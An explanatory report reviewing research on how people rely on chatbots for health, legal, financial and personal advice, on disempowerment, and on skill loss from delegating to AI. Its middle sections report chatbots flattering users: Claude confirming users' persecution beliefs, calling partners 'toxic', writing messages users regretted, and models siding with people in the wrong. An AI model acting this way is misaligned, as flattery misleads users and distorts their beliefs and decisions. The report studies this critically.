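Experiments show that people sometimes distrust advice from algorithms and sometimes prefer it. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite research on "algorithm aversion", in which people stopped relying on a program after seeing it make a mistake, and on "algorithm appreciation", in which people gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The reasons a chatbot gives also matter. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Landes and colleagues (2026) in which people rarely adopted an AI's moral advice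 when it was poorly justified.

People's actions after asking a chatbot are better evidence of whether they consulted it or delegated to it than their stated trust in it. In JUSTICE's survey, only 6% of chatbot users relied on the chatbot alone for their legal problem. Chatbot users used 3.7 sources on average, compared with 1.9 for people who had not used a chatbot. In KFF's poll, 58% of those who had asked AI about their physical health later saw a doctor or another health professional, as did 42% of those who had asked about their mental health.

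The rest did not necessarily delegate. A person with a cold may have asked how long it would last and had no reason to see a doctor. Using a second source does not rule out delegation either, since someone can read three websites and still do whatever the chatbot recommended. But the results are consistent with most people consulting chatbots alongside other sources and a minority consulting only the chatbot.

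*Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports a July 2026 survey by the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who had investments or were considering them. While 86% understood that they should check the sources an AI refers to, 38% thought it was fine to base an investment decision on AI alone. These answers describe attitudes, so they don't show how many people had made such a decision.

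### Why some people stop at the chatbot

Cost affects what people do after asking a chatbot more than whether they ask it. In Pew's June survey, 48% of upper-income Americans used chatbots for health, compared with 28% of those on lower incomes. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026), a survey of 4,641 people in seven countries, found that high socioeconomic status was the strongest predictor of using AI for emotional support. The pattern would be reversed if most users were people who could not afford a professional.

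People with little money, though, have fewer ways to check a chatbot's answer. KFF found that 19% of people who had used AI for health gave the cost of seeing a professional as a major reason, as did 32% of those with household incomes below $40,000. Another 18% of users, and 38% of those under 30, had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. That may help explain why 21% of all adults under 30 had asked AI about their physical health and then not seen a doctor, about twice the share among older adults. People who want a second opinion but can't get one may end up delegating the decision to the chatbot.

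The most common reason people give for taking personal decisions to chatbots is speed. In KFF's survey, 65% of people who used chatbots for health called it a major reason. Chatbots are available at night, and someone who has to decide before a clinic opens may act on a chatbot's answer alone.

Privacy also makes chatbots attractive. KFF found that 36% of health users said a major reason was that they felt more comfortable looking things up privately. Of the young Europeans in the Reuters report, 51% found it easy to discuss mental health and personal issues with a chatbot, compared with 37% for psychologists and 68% for friends. These conversations are private from other people, but not from the company that runs the chatbot. Privacy also has a drawback for the decision, because people who don't know about it can't help. For example, a friend who doesn't know that a woman is thinking of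 leaving her job can't remind her that she felt the same way last winter and was glad she stayed.

A confident, well-argued reply may discourage checking. Landes and colleagues' experiment suggests that people notice poor reasons, but a model can give good-sounding reasons for bad advice, as it did for the evaluators at MIT Solve. Luettgau and colleagues found that people followed advice more often when the model had flattered them, though their trial did not assign flattery at random. People may also check less if they wrongly believe they are protected. In the FCA's survey, 44% wrongly thought that AI-generated financial information was regulated, and 32% expected compensation if the advice went wrong.

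Repeated success may be the strongest influence, since people have less reason to check a source whose advice has worked before. In the DeepMind trial, willingness to take advice rose even without personalisation, and Luettgau and colleagues found that experienced chatbot users were more likely to follow advice. But success is hard to judge in personal matters. If someone apologises to her sister on a chatbot's advice and they make up, she cannot know whether they would have made up anyway. In Pew's June survey, 95% of health users found the information at least somewhat helpful, which is a measure of satisfaction rather than accuracy.

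### Compared with whom

Whether a chatbot's advice helps depends on what the person would have done without it. Suppose a landlord refuses to return a tenant's deposit, and the tenant has a 90% chance of getting it back with a solicitor, 60% with a letter drafted by a chatbot, and 10% by doing nothing.

If 30 of the 100 tenants would have hired a solicitor and 70 would have done nothing, 34 would have recovered their deposits without chatbots. If all 100 use a chatbot instead, 60 recover them, but among the 30 who would have hired a solicitor, the number who succeed falls from 27 to 18. If 70 would have hired a solicitor and 30 would have done nothing, switching everyone to a chatbot lowers the total from 66 to 60. With either mix, the most tenants recover their deposits when those who can get a solicitor use one and the others use a chatbot.

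About 32% of adults in England and Wales who have a legal problem get no professional help with it, according to the Legal Services Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services*. In one of the conversations that people shared with JUSTICE, a person whom a bailiff had contacted about council tax on a former home asked a chatbot for a script to use on the phone. People who had a lawyer also used chatbots, for example to translate the lawyer's email into "normal person language".

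In JUSTICE's figures, 33.9% of chatbot users with a dispute had asked a solicitor for advice, compared with 44.6% of other people with a dispute, but chatbot users were somewhat more likely to have contacted a free advice service. This doesn't establish whether chatbots replace solicitors. Some users may have decided that the chatbot was enough, while others may have turned to it because they could not afford a solicitor. Chatbot users tended to be younger, male and in work, so the people who most need legal help may not be the ones who benefit.

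Few people have a professional to consult about money either. Of the Americans in Gallup's poll who had looked for guidance, 32% had asked a financial adviser, and only 14% of the youngest adults had. For the rest, AI advice is useful if it is better than what they would do by themselves. Taha Choukhmane, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that following it would bring people's saving, spending and investing closer to what is optimal in standard economic models, according to MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice*. The advice was weaker on how to adjust spending after a change in income, when people without an adviser may need the most help.

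For many everyday questions, the most realistic alternative to a chatbot is a search engine. In KFF's poll, 68% of adults had used one for health information in the past year, more than twice the share who had asked AI. Many search engines now put an AI-generated summary above the results, so people who only used a search engine may have read a model's answer too.

Online forums are another alternative to chatbots. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts compared advice from language models with the most popular replies on Reddit, and ranked the models' advice higher overall and for effectiveness and warmth. They preferred GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, so a newer model does not necessarily give better personal advice. The experts judged only the text of the advice and did not see what happened to anyone who took it.

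Friends and family are the hardest to compare with chatbots, because people want more from them than good advice. Among Americans who use AI for social or emotional purposes, 59% would still rather talk to friends or family, while 11% would rather talk to the AI. The DeepMind trial found signs that this preference could weaken. After five days, people in two of the three groups were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than at the start. The third group, whose chatbot used survey information, showed no such drop for friends and experts. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the drop could have another cause, such as answering the same questions a second time. The trial also relied on how comfortable people said they were, and did not check whether they stopped calling their friends.

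## When relying on a chatbot distorts beliefs, values or actions

Following a chatbot's advice does no harm if the advice is sound and suits the person. In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud (2026) tried to measure how often conversations with Claude might do harm. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and Douglas and Duvenaud had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

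### What counts as disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgements are not her own, or her actions do not fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might lead her to believe that the land is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. Or she might know the facts but give in, without noticing, to pressure to put economic needs above protecting nature, even though she doesn't really rank them that way. Or she might know the facts and want to save the forest, but be short of time and submit a chatbot-drafted public comment that misstates her position.

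Only the public comment is clearly a case of delegation. A false claim about scrubland could lead her to the wrong conclusion even if she deliberated over it for weeks. Delegation can also be harmless. If the draft had said what she thinks, she would have lost nothing by handing over the writing.

For the same reason, deference alone, such as a child's to a parent or a patient's to a doctor, doesn't count as disempowerment. A doctor could disempower a patient because she controls the prescriptions and knows more about the illness, but she does so only if she acts against what the patient considers his own interests. Losing a skill doesn't count either, if the person can still understand her situation and act on her values.

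Value judgements are the hardest of the three to assess, because people also change their minds for good reasons. If a chatbot persuades the woman with a fair argument that the town needs homes, it has not necessarily distorted her judgement. A researcher could hardly tell distortion from fair persuasion unless the woman later regretted the change.

### Rating 1.5 million conversations

A transcript rarely shows what the user values or does afterwards. Sharma and colleagues therefore mainly rated disempowerment potential, how far a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, whether or not it did. They randomly sampled about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, filtered out those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, then rated the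 potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe.

The rating for beliefs depends mostly on what Claude did, from leaving a wrong statistic uncorrected (mild) to confirming a delusion (severe). For actions, it depends mostly on how much the user delegated. Asking "should I send this now?" is rated mild, while asking whether to apply for a job, what to put in the cover letter and what to wear to the interview is rated moderate. Many moderate ratings for actions may therefore describe harmless deference, since an applicant who got good advice and the job would still be rated moderate.

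Opus also looked for signs of actual distortion in conversations with moderate or severe potential for it. A user might say she had acted on a false belief, or that she regretted sending a message Claude wrote. The table combines the results with figures from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Distortion of | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
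| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

In 0.076% of conversations there was severe potential to distort beliefs, while 0.048% showed signs that beliefs had been distorted and 0.018% showed signs that actions had been. Among conversations with moderate or severe potential, signs of actual distortion appeared in about one in ten for beliefs and one in fifty for actions.

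The risk varied by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with about 5% for health and under 1% for software. Software came up in about 40% of all conversations, which is one reason the overall rates are low.

Claude distorted beliefs more often by agreeing with what the user already suspected than by inventing facts, which it rarely did. These suspicions were most commonly about what another person was thinking or feeling. In some of the severe cases, users described ordinary technical glitches or coincidences as evidence that someone was persecuting them, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED". When it distorted value judgements, it typically judged someone's character, such as by calling a partner "toxic". When it distorted actions, it wrote complete messages for users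 to send to a romantic interest, sometimes with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. Users mostly asked for these judgements and messages and seldom objected to them. Some who sent the messages regretted it, and one wrote that "it wasn't me".

### How far to trust the rates

A model, Opus, rated the conversations, and the check on its ratings was small. One person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, covering the three kinds of distortion and four risk factors, such as emotional attachment to Claude. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is less impressive than it sounds because the scale has only four levels, so a judge that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every correct rating except "severe".

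Even a small error rate can distort a count of rare cases. Opus rated about 1,140 conversations as severe for beliefs. If it wrongly gave that rating to just 0.5% of the 110,233 conversations it read, about 550 of the 1,140 would be mistakes, and a check on 50 conversations can't rule that out. Other errors could make the count too low. In a separate test, the filter threw out about 12% of the conversations that had moderate or severe potential, and Opus may also miss excessive agreement by another version of Claude. Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture rather than precise rates, so 0.076% is best read as roughly one in a thousand.

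A rate of 0.076% would still affect 76,000 conversations a day if people had 100 million chatbot conversations daily. Sharma and colleagues consider 100 million conservative, but the calculation also assumes that Claude's rate applies to every chatbot. Other chatbots behave differently and attract different users, and Claude's models have changed since December 2025. The researchers published their instructions to the judging model so that other companies could repeat the study.

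The 76,000 are also conversations, not people, because the study didn't follow users from one conversation to the next. Suppose 100 people each have ten conversations about their relationships in a year, and 8% of the 1,000 conversations have moderate or severe potential. If those 80 conversations were spread at random, about 57 people would have at least one, but it's also possible that the same eight people had all of them. The study's data can't distinguish between these patterns.

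The study did not follow up with users, so Opus could detect actual harm only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation. Someone who sends a message and loses a friend over it may never tell Claude. Sharma and colleagues therefore think their figures for actual distortion are probably minimums. That is plausible for actions, but the figures for beliefs could also be too high. Opus had to judge from the transcript alone whether a belief was false, and it may have counted some true ones, such as a user's correct belief that her colleagues were plotting against her.

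### The rise during 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Rating a conversation sends it to Anthropic, which keeps it longer. In a sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

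The rise began soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in May, but it continued gradually over several months, so the new models can't be the whole explanation. Personal topics also became more common, but the share rose within those topics too. Users may have become more willing to tell Claude about their troubles, or people in difficulty may have become a larger share of those who give feedback.

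Better models could have produced a rise even if people hadn't changed how they use Claude for personal matters. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 50 have disempowerment potential and 500 are complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model halves the complaints, users rate only 750 conversations, and the same 50 make up 6.7% of rated conversations instead of 5%. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations. The trend is a reason to keep measuring, but it doesn't establish that chatbots were becoming more harmful.

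### Why users approve

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than other conversations, and this held for all three kinds of distortion. Approval was below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, but this is partly a result of how such cases were identified, since regret was one of the signs Opus looked for. Approval stayed above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, perhaps because they didn't know they had been misled.

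High approval could also mean that users valued the help, since ratings don't measure what they would have thought of a more cautious reply. For the 51 daily users in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, a feeling of greater agency often outweighed worries about accuracy, but a user who had formed a false belief could feel the same way.

Approval matters because AI companies train a "preference model" to predict which replies people will like, then adjust the chatbot towards replies that score well. Sharma and colleagues tested one of these models on 360 prompts written to invite disempowering replies. For each prompt, Claude produced 32 replies and the preference model picked the one it scored highest. Picking from more replies did not make the chosen reply much more or less likely to be disempowering. On this test, training with the preference model would neither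 have made the problem much worse nor have corrected it.

### Experiments with flattering chatbots

Sycophancy was the most common way in which Claude could distort beliefs. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the best-known experiments on how it affects people, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

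They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in such a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers told the model to treat the person's actions as either "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or the opposite (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, an earlier version of the paper).

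| Flattering compared with critical replies | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | 43% to 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 21% to 28% lower | 10% lower |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had read flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read critical ones. Neither a warmer tone nor being told that the reply came from a person changed how right participants felt they were.

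People who discussed a real conflict with the flattering model trusted it 8% to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. The paper's title uses the word "dependence" for what is only a stated intention to use the model again.

The main weakness is that Cheng and colleagues had no neutral comparison. In the real conflicts, people rated how right they had been at roughly 5.2 out of 7 after flattery and 4.2 after criticism. Without ratings from people who had talked to nobody, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from flattery raising the ratings and how much from criticism lowering them. The researchers had considered neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval.

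Shaoshuai Meng, a researcher at Peking University, raised a different objection in a letter to *Science*, which Simanaitis (2026) quotes in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*. Meng pointed out that people flatter each other too, so strangers' verdicts on Reddit may be the wrong standard for judging a chatbot. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single comparison is perfect, because people use chatbots as advisers, editors and neutral outsiders. They had found similar results using judgements from paid online workers. It remains unknown whether friends would have been as lenient as the models.

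### Three weeks of flattery

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

Participants in the flattering group became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family. Their preference for friends and family was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than in the neutral group. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 compared with 5.70, but they didn't spend less time with other people. They were no more certain of their views and no less willing to admit that they might be wrong.

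In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who had one conversation with a flattering chatbot did not blame the other side in a conflict more than people who talked to a neutral chatbot. This suggests that some of the gap Cheng and colleagues found came from the critical chatbot, although blaming the other side isn't the same as feeling in the right.

Whether people want more flattery depends on what they compare it with. Given a choice of a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 54.6% of 500 people chose the flattering one, mostly because they felt understood. But in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), people rated an ordinary model about as highly as two versions instructed to flatter. They found a version that put accuracy first less respectful and less satisfying, although it kept to the truth under pressure in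 82% of answers, compared with 60% for the ordinary model. Ordinary chatbots may already flatter people about as much as people want. If so, a company that relies on user approval has little reason to add or remove flattery.

### When flattering advice brings people closer together

If a chatbot's flattery reinforces what people already think, those who lean in opposite directions should move further apart after talking to it. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* with 1,500 people and 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Before deciding, they talked to an ordinary chatbot, one instructed to flatter more, or no chatbot at all.

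The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the participant's side than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to it than with no chat. Of 249 researchers who made predictions beforehand, 82% expected the opposite. With the extra-flattering chatbot, the gap between the two sides was about the same as with no chat.

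Conlon and Schwardmann think people learn something from a chatbot's arguments and discount the flattery they have come to expect. In support of this, the ordinary chatbot made answers 0.12 standard deviations more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. This result is the best evidence that a chatbot can flatter people without making their decisions worse.

The result is less reassuring for decisions that depend on values. Suppose one person wants to keep most of her money and another wants to give half of it away, but both give a quarter after talking to the same chatbot. Each may have learned of a good argument they had missed. Or the chatbot may have drawn both of them towards the size of gift it tends to present as reasonable, which Sharma and colleagues would call a distortion of value judgement. Participants felt more confident in their decisions, but that fits either explanation.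 None of the 30 decisions involved a quarrel with a partner, where the chatbot has only one side's account and can't supply the missing facts.

### Good advice that weakens judgement

None of these studies measures whether good advice can gradually make people worse at deciding for themselves. Suppose the accountant asks Claude about one decision every day for a year, each in a new conversation, and always gets accurate advice that suits her. By the end of the year she might not have made a decision alone in months, but Opus would probably rate each conversation "none" or "mild" because each contains only one question.

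Sharma and colleagues could reply that she isn't disempowered, since her beliefs are accurate and her actions fit her values. Their definition concerns what happens to a person in a situation, not what she is capable of. But they make an exception for skills people need to see their situation accurately or recognise what matters to them, and judging a decision for oneself is surely one of those. Their definition therefore covers this harm if it eventually leads her astray, but researchers can't detect it by reading one conversation at a time. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviews, studies that follow users across many conversations, and randomised trials. A trial would also need a period without the chatbot to test how well participants decide on their own.

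## Whether delegation weakens skills

In several experiments, people used a language model and were then tested without it. The experiments covered programming, mathematics and reading rather than personal decisions, and most lasted under two hours.

### Four outcomes

If an accountant has a model do her monthly reconciliations, she puts less effort into them, and her trainee, who has never done one by hand, doesn't learn how. After two years the accountant may no longer be able to do one herself. This is skill loss, a decline in a person's ability to do a task unaided after a model has been doing it. Either person might also become unable to tell whether the model's reconciliation is right.

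The Next Web's *Never-skilling* uses "deskilling" for the loss of skill the accountant would suffer and "never-skilling" for her trainee's failure to develop that skill in the first place. These are different effects, so an experiment on beginners provides little evidence of whether experts forget.

Less effort does not always lead to the other three outcomes. The accountant may spend the time she saves on harder work, and may still spot a bad reconciliation long after she has become slow at doing one. Effort matters more for the trainee. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) draws on older research which found that recalling things, noticing mistakes and correcting them often make practice feel harder but learning last longer. A trainee may therefore learn less if a model does these things for her.

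### What satellite navigation shows about influence

Habitual use of satellite navigation seems to weaken spatial memory, according to research cited by Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*. A driver who has followed it for years may be unable to cross her own city without it. Losing this skill doesn't reduce her influence over her life, because she still decides where to go, can see whether she has arrived, and can switch to another app if one sends her the wrong way.

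She would lose some influence if she could no longer tell a good route from a bad one. The app's owner could then send her past shops that pay for the traffic, and she might never notice the extra ten minutes. She would also lose influence if there were only one app and no maps or road signs, because she would have to accept its owner's terms. A public body can lose influence in the same way. If nobody at the city council can question the company's traffic figures, the company gains a say in where the council builds roads, even though each driver has handed over only the chore of choosing a route.

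People lose influence when they lose a skill they needed to choose their aims, to notice that something had gone wrong, or to manage without the machine. A driver can see that she has arrived at the wrong address, but mistakes in a contract or a computer program are much harder to see. For work done by language models, the ability to judge the result is usually the skill that matters most for influence.

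### Programmers learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study carried out at Anthropic, is the most detailed experiment on failure to learn. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

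The AI group scored 4.15 marks lower on the 27-mark quiz, or about 15 percentage points. The paper describes this as 17%, and Anthropic's summary gives averages of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the other group. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The gap was widest on debugging, or finding out why code fails. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the median AI user. Shen and Tamkin think people learned by fixing these errors themselves.

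The participants had little reason to learn Trio, since they received a flat fee and would probably never need the library again. They also took the quiz straight after the tasks, so the result doesn't show whether the gap would have lasted. The assistant was a chatbot. Shen and Tamkin expect a coding agent to have a larger effect because it requires even less of the user.

### School mathematics with two kinds of chatbot

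*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment, with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students practised it and then took an exam without help. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise with only textbooks and notes, with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a tutor version of that chatbot. The tutor's prompt included the correct solutions and instructions to give hints instead of answers.

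The table shows estimated average scores, based on the results in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the working paper.

| | No AI | Plain chatbot | Tutor version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice problems | 28% | 42% | 65% |
| Exam without AI | 32% | 27% | 32% |

Students who had practised with the plain chatbot scored 17% lower on the exam than those who had practised without AI. This is a relative difference, equal to about five percentage points, so the gap is smaller than the one Shen and Tamkin also report as 17%.

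Bastani and colleagues conclude that students did worse on the exam mainly because they had used the plain chatbot as a "crutch" to get answers. The chatbot's mistakes were another possible cause, since it solved the practice problems correctly only about half the time. But faulty reasoning by the chatbot on a practice problem did not significantly lower students' scores on the matching exam problem.

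The tutor version avoided the harm. It was both more accurate than the plain chatbot and less likely to give answers, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences. Students who used the tutor did more than twice as well on practice problems, but it didn't raise their exam scores. Practice scores alone would therefore have greatly overstated what they had learned.

### Giving up sooner

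*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans in total. Participants worked through a series of problems with or without an assistant based on GPT-5. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

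| Final three problems | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. This removed 41 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a test taken before the AI was available. The gap in solved problems shrank from 16 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

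People don't forget how to add fractions in ten minutes. The participants without AI had just had more practice, while those with it had suddenly lost a tool that gave them correct answers. Liu and colleagues also suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and harder. The results therefore point more to reduced practice and effort than to lost skill. People can also skip a fraction problem without losing any influence, so the results do little to support gradual disempowerment, though the researchers present them as cognitive evidence for it.

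### Essays and mental effort

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) recorded electrical activity in the brains of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or without any tools. Each person kept the same condition for three sessions. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain areas, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them. In a fourth session, 18 participants swapped conditions, and those who had used ChatGPT still showed reduced connectivity when they wrote without it.

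The study's evidence is weak, although the study received a lot of attention. In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that a reliable comparison would have needed about 159 people. They also point out that the researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests without clearly explaining how they corrected for chance findings, and that lower connectivity doesn't necessarily mean less thought. The study's results and discussion sections contradict each other on which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session.

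The trouble with quoting is easier to explain, because people are less likely to remember a sentence they didn't write. The result may reflect how much of the writing participants had delegated, and it doesn't show that their memory or writing had become worse.

Surveys also suggest that people think less when they use AI. In a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues, cited by Shen and Tamkin, knowledge workers reported putting in less mental effort when using generative AI. In a study of 666 people by Gerlich, described in *PAUSE* (2026), those who used AI tools more scored lower on critical thinking, especially if they were young. Neither survey can show that AI weakened anyone's thinking. People who dislike demanding mental work may use AI more, and someone who spends less effort on a routine report may be using their time well.

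### Finding faults in generated code

Oertel and colleagues tested whether people can judge code that a model wrote. They had 35 students, academics and professional developers write one short piece of code alone and another with a chatbot. The researchers then planted errors in both and asked participants to find them. On average, participants found 11% more errors in the code they wrote themselves, and finished 20% faster. Those who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood the code significantly less well.

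These differences are modest and concern knowledge of one piece of code rather than a general ability to judge code. Programmers have always found a colleague's code harder to check than their own. The tasks were also very small. In a large program, a team could accept thousands of changes that nobody fully understands, particularly if people are reviewing code less thoroughly. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) reviews programmers' own accounts of this problem. According to Oertel and colleagues, it found that gaps in understanding can build up unnoticed when developers accept AI's solutions without working out how they function.

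Shen and Tamkin's debugging result is closer to a test of general judgement. It suggests that beginners who rely on AI may not develop the ability to check its work. None of these experiments shows experienced people losing judgement they already had.

### Asking for answers, explanations or checks

People who used the same assistant in different ways learned very different amounts. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group and sorted the programmers by how they had worked.

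| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

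Programmers who asked the assistant for explanations scored about as well on the quiz as those without AI, or better. Checking afterwards helped only if people did it to improve their own understanding, and those who had the assistant do the checking scored lowest. Typing out the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to scores.

The groups are tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant. More curious programmers may have asked more questions and would have learned more anyway. Liu and colleagues' second experiment has the same self-selection problem. People who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the fraction problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints and 77% for those who had no AI. But people who had access to the AI and said they didn't use it solved 89%. Access to an unused chatbot can't have made them better at fractions,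 so part of the difference between the groups must come from differences between the people in them.

Randomised comparisons of different kinds of help are stronger evidence, but Fan counts only three, including the one by Bastani and colleagues. In another, by Kumar and colleagues, 968 adults practised responding to people with empathy, and those who had an AI assess and guide their attempts improved substantially. The third, by Alsaiari and colleagues, suggests that students can be given too little help. Students who received only prompts to reflect on their work were less likely to revise it than students who were told what to change, and combining the two worked best.

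The studies suggest that people learn more when they do the main part of the task themselves and use the model for hints, explanations or feedback. Asking for the answer is the riskiest approach for a beginner, but it may just be quicker for someone who already has the skill.

### Evidence that people learn with AI

In some experiments, AI helped people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study a new topic with or without AI. Those with AI scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on a test, enough to move an average student to about the 60th percentile, and the gain was still there a week later. They gained partly because they spent less time writing and more time looking for information. Fan notes that students who used the AI to explain concepts gained most, while those who had it generate text lost their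 gains once they no longer had the AI.

Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, tested AI help in mathematics exercises that students had to repeat until they got three in a row right. The combination somewhat improved performance on a later test, but the result was only marginally significant.

In Anthropic's survey, 68% of respondents said they learned more with AI, and 57% said it had made their skills more valuable. People who handed over more whole tasks were more likely to say their skills had gained value. They may be right about that, but Bastani and colleagues' results give reason to doubt people's reports of their own learning. Students who had used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those who had used the tutor version wrongly thought they had done better on the exam.

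Novices in customer service produce more with a model, but that doesn't show they could do as well without it. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wiles and colleagues in which AI let consultants without technical training do data science. The researchers compared the AI to an "exoskeleton", because the consultants' new abilities disappeared when they no longer had it.

A more hopeful argument is that people will exchange old skills for new ones. A programmer who writes less code may get better at specifying what she wants and checking what she receives, and it may not matter if she forgets the exact commands. Shen and Tamkin accept part of this argument. Their quiz left out code-writing and tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, which they consider more important for supervising AI. But the group that used AI did worse on these skills, so using a model doesn't automatically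 teach people to supervise it.

### Evidence over months and years

The longer studies mostly concern students. Fan describes a 120-person experiment by Barcaui (2025) in which those who had studied with unrestricted access to a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. A delayed test is better evidence than a same-day quiz, but the result shows that people learned less, not that they lost something they once knew.

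Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) examined 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the kinds of problems AI could easily solve. Fan reports that the students' later results fell on supervised tests and rose on unsupervised ones. The obvious explanation is that students used AI for unsupervised work and learned less from it. Since nobody assigned students to use AI, other changes over those years could also have contributed.

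The best-known study of experienced professionals concerns image-recognition AI used in colonoscopy, not language models. In this observational study, which Liu and colleagues cite, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) reported a risk that doctors lose skill after working with the AI.

Fan concludes that the evidence doesn't show whether delegation weakens skills across the whole population. AI companies have records of millions of conversations but don't know what users can do without the model. Experiments measure that directly, but only for small groups in particular settings.

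### How to test for lasting loss

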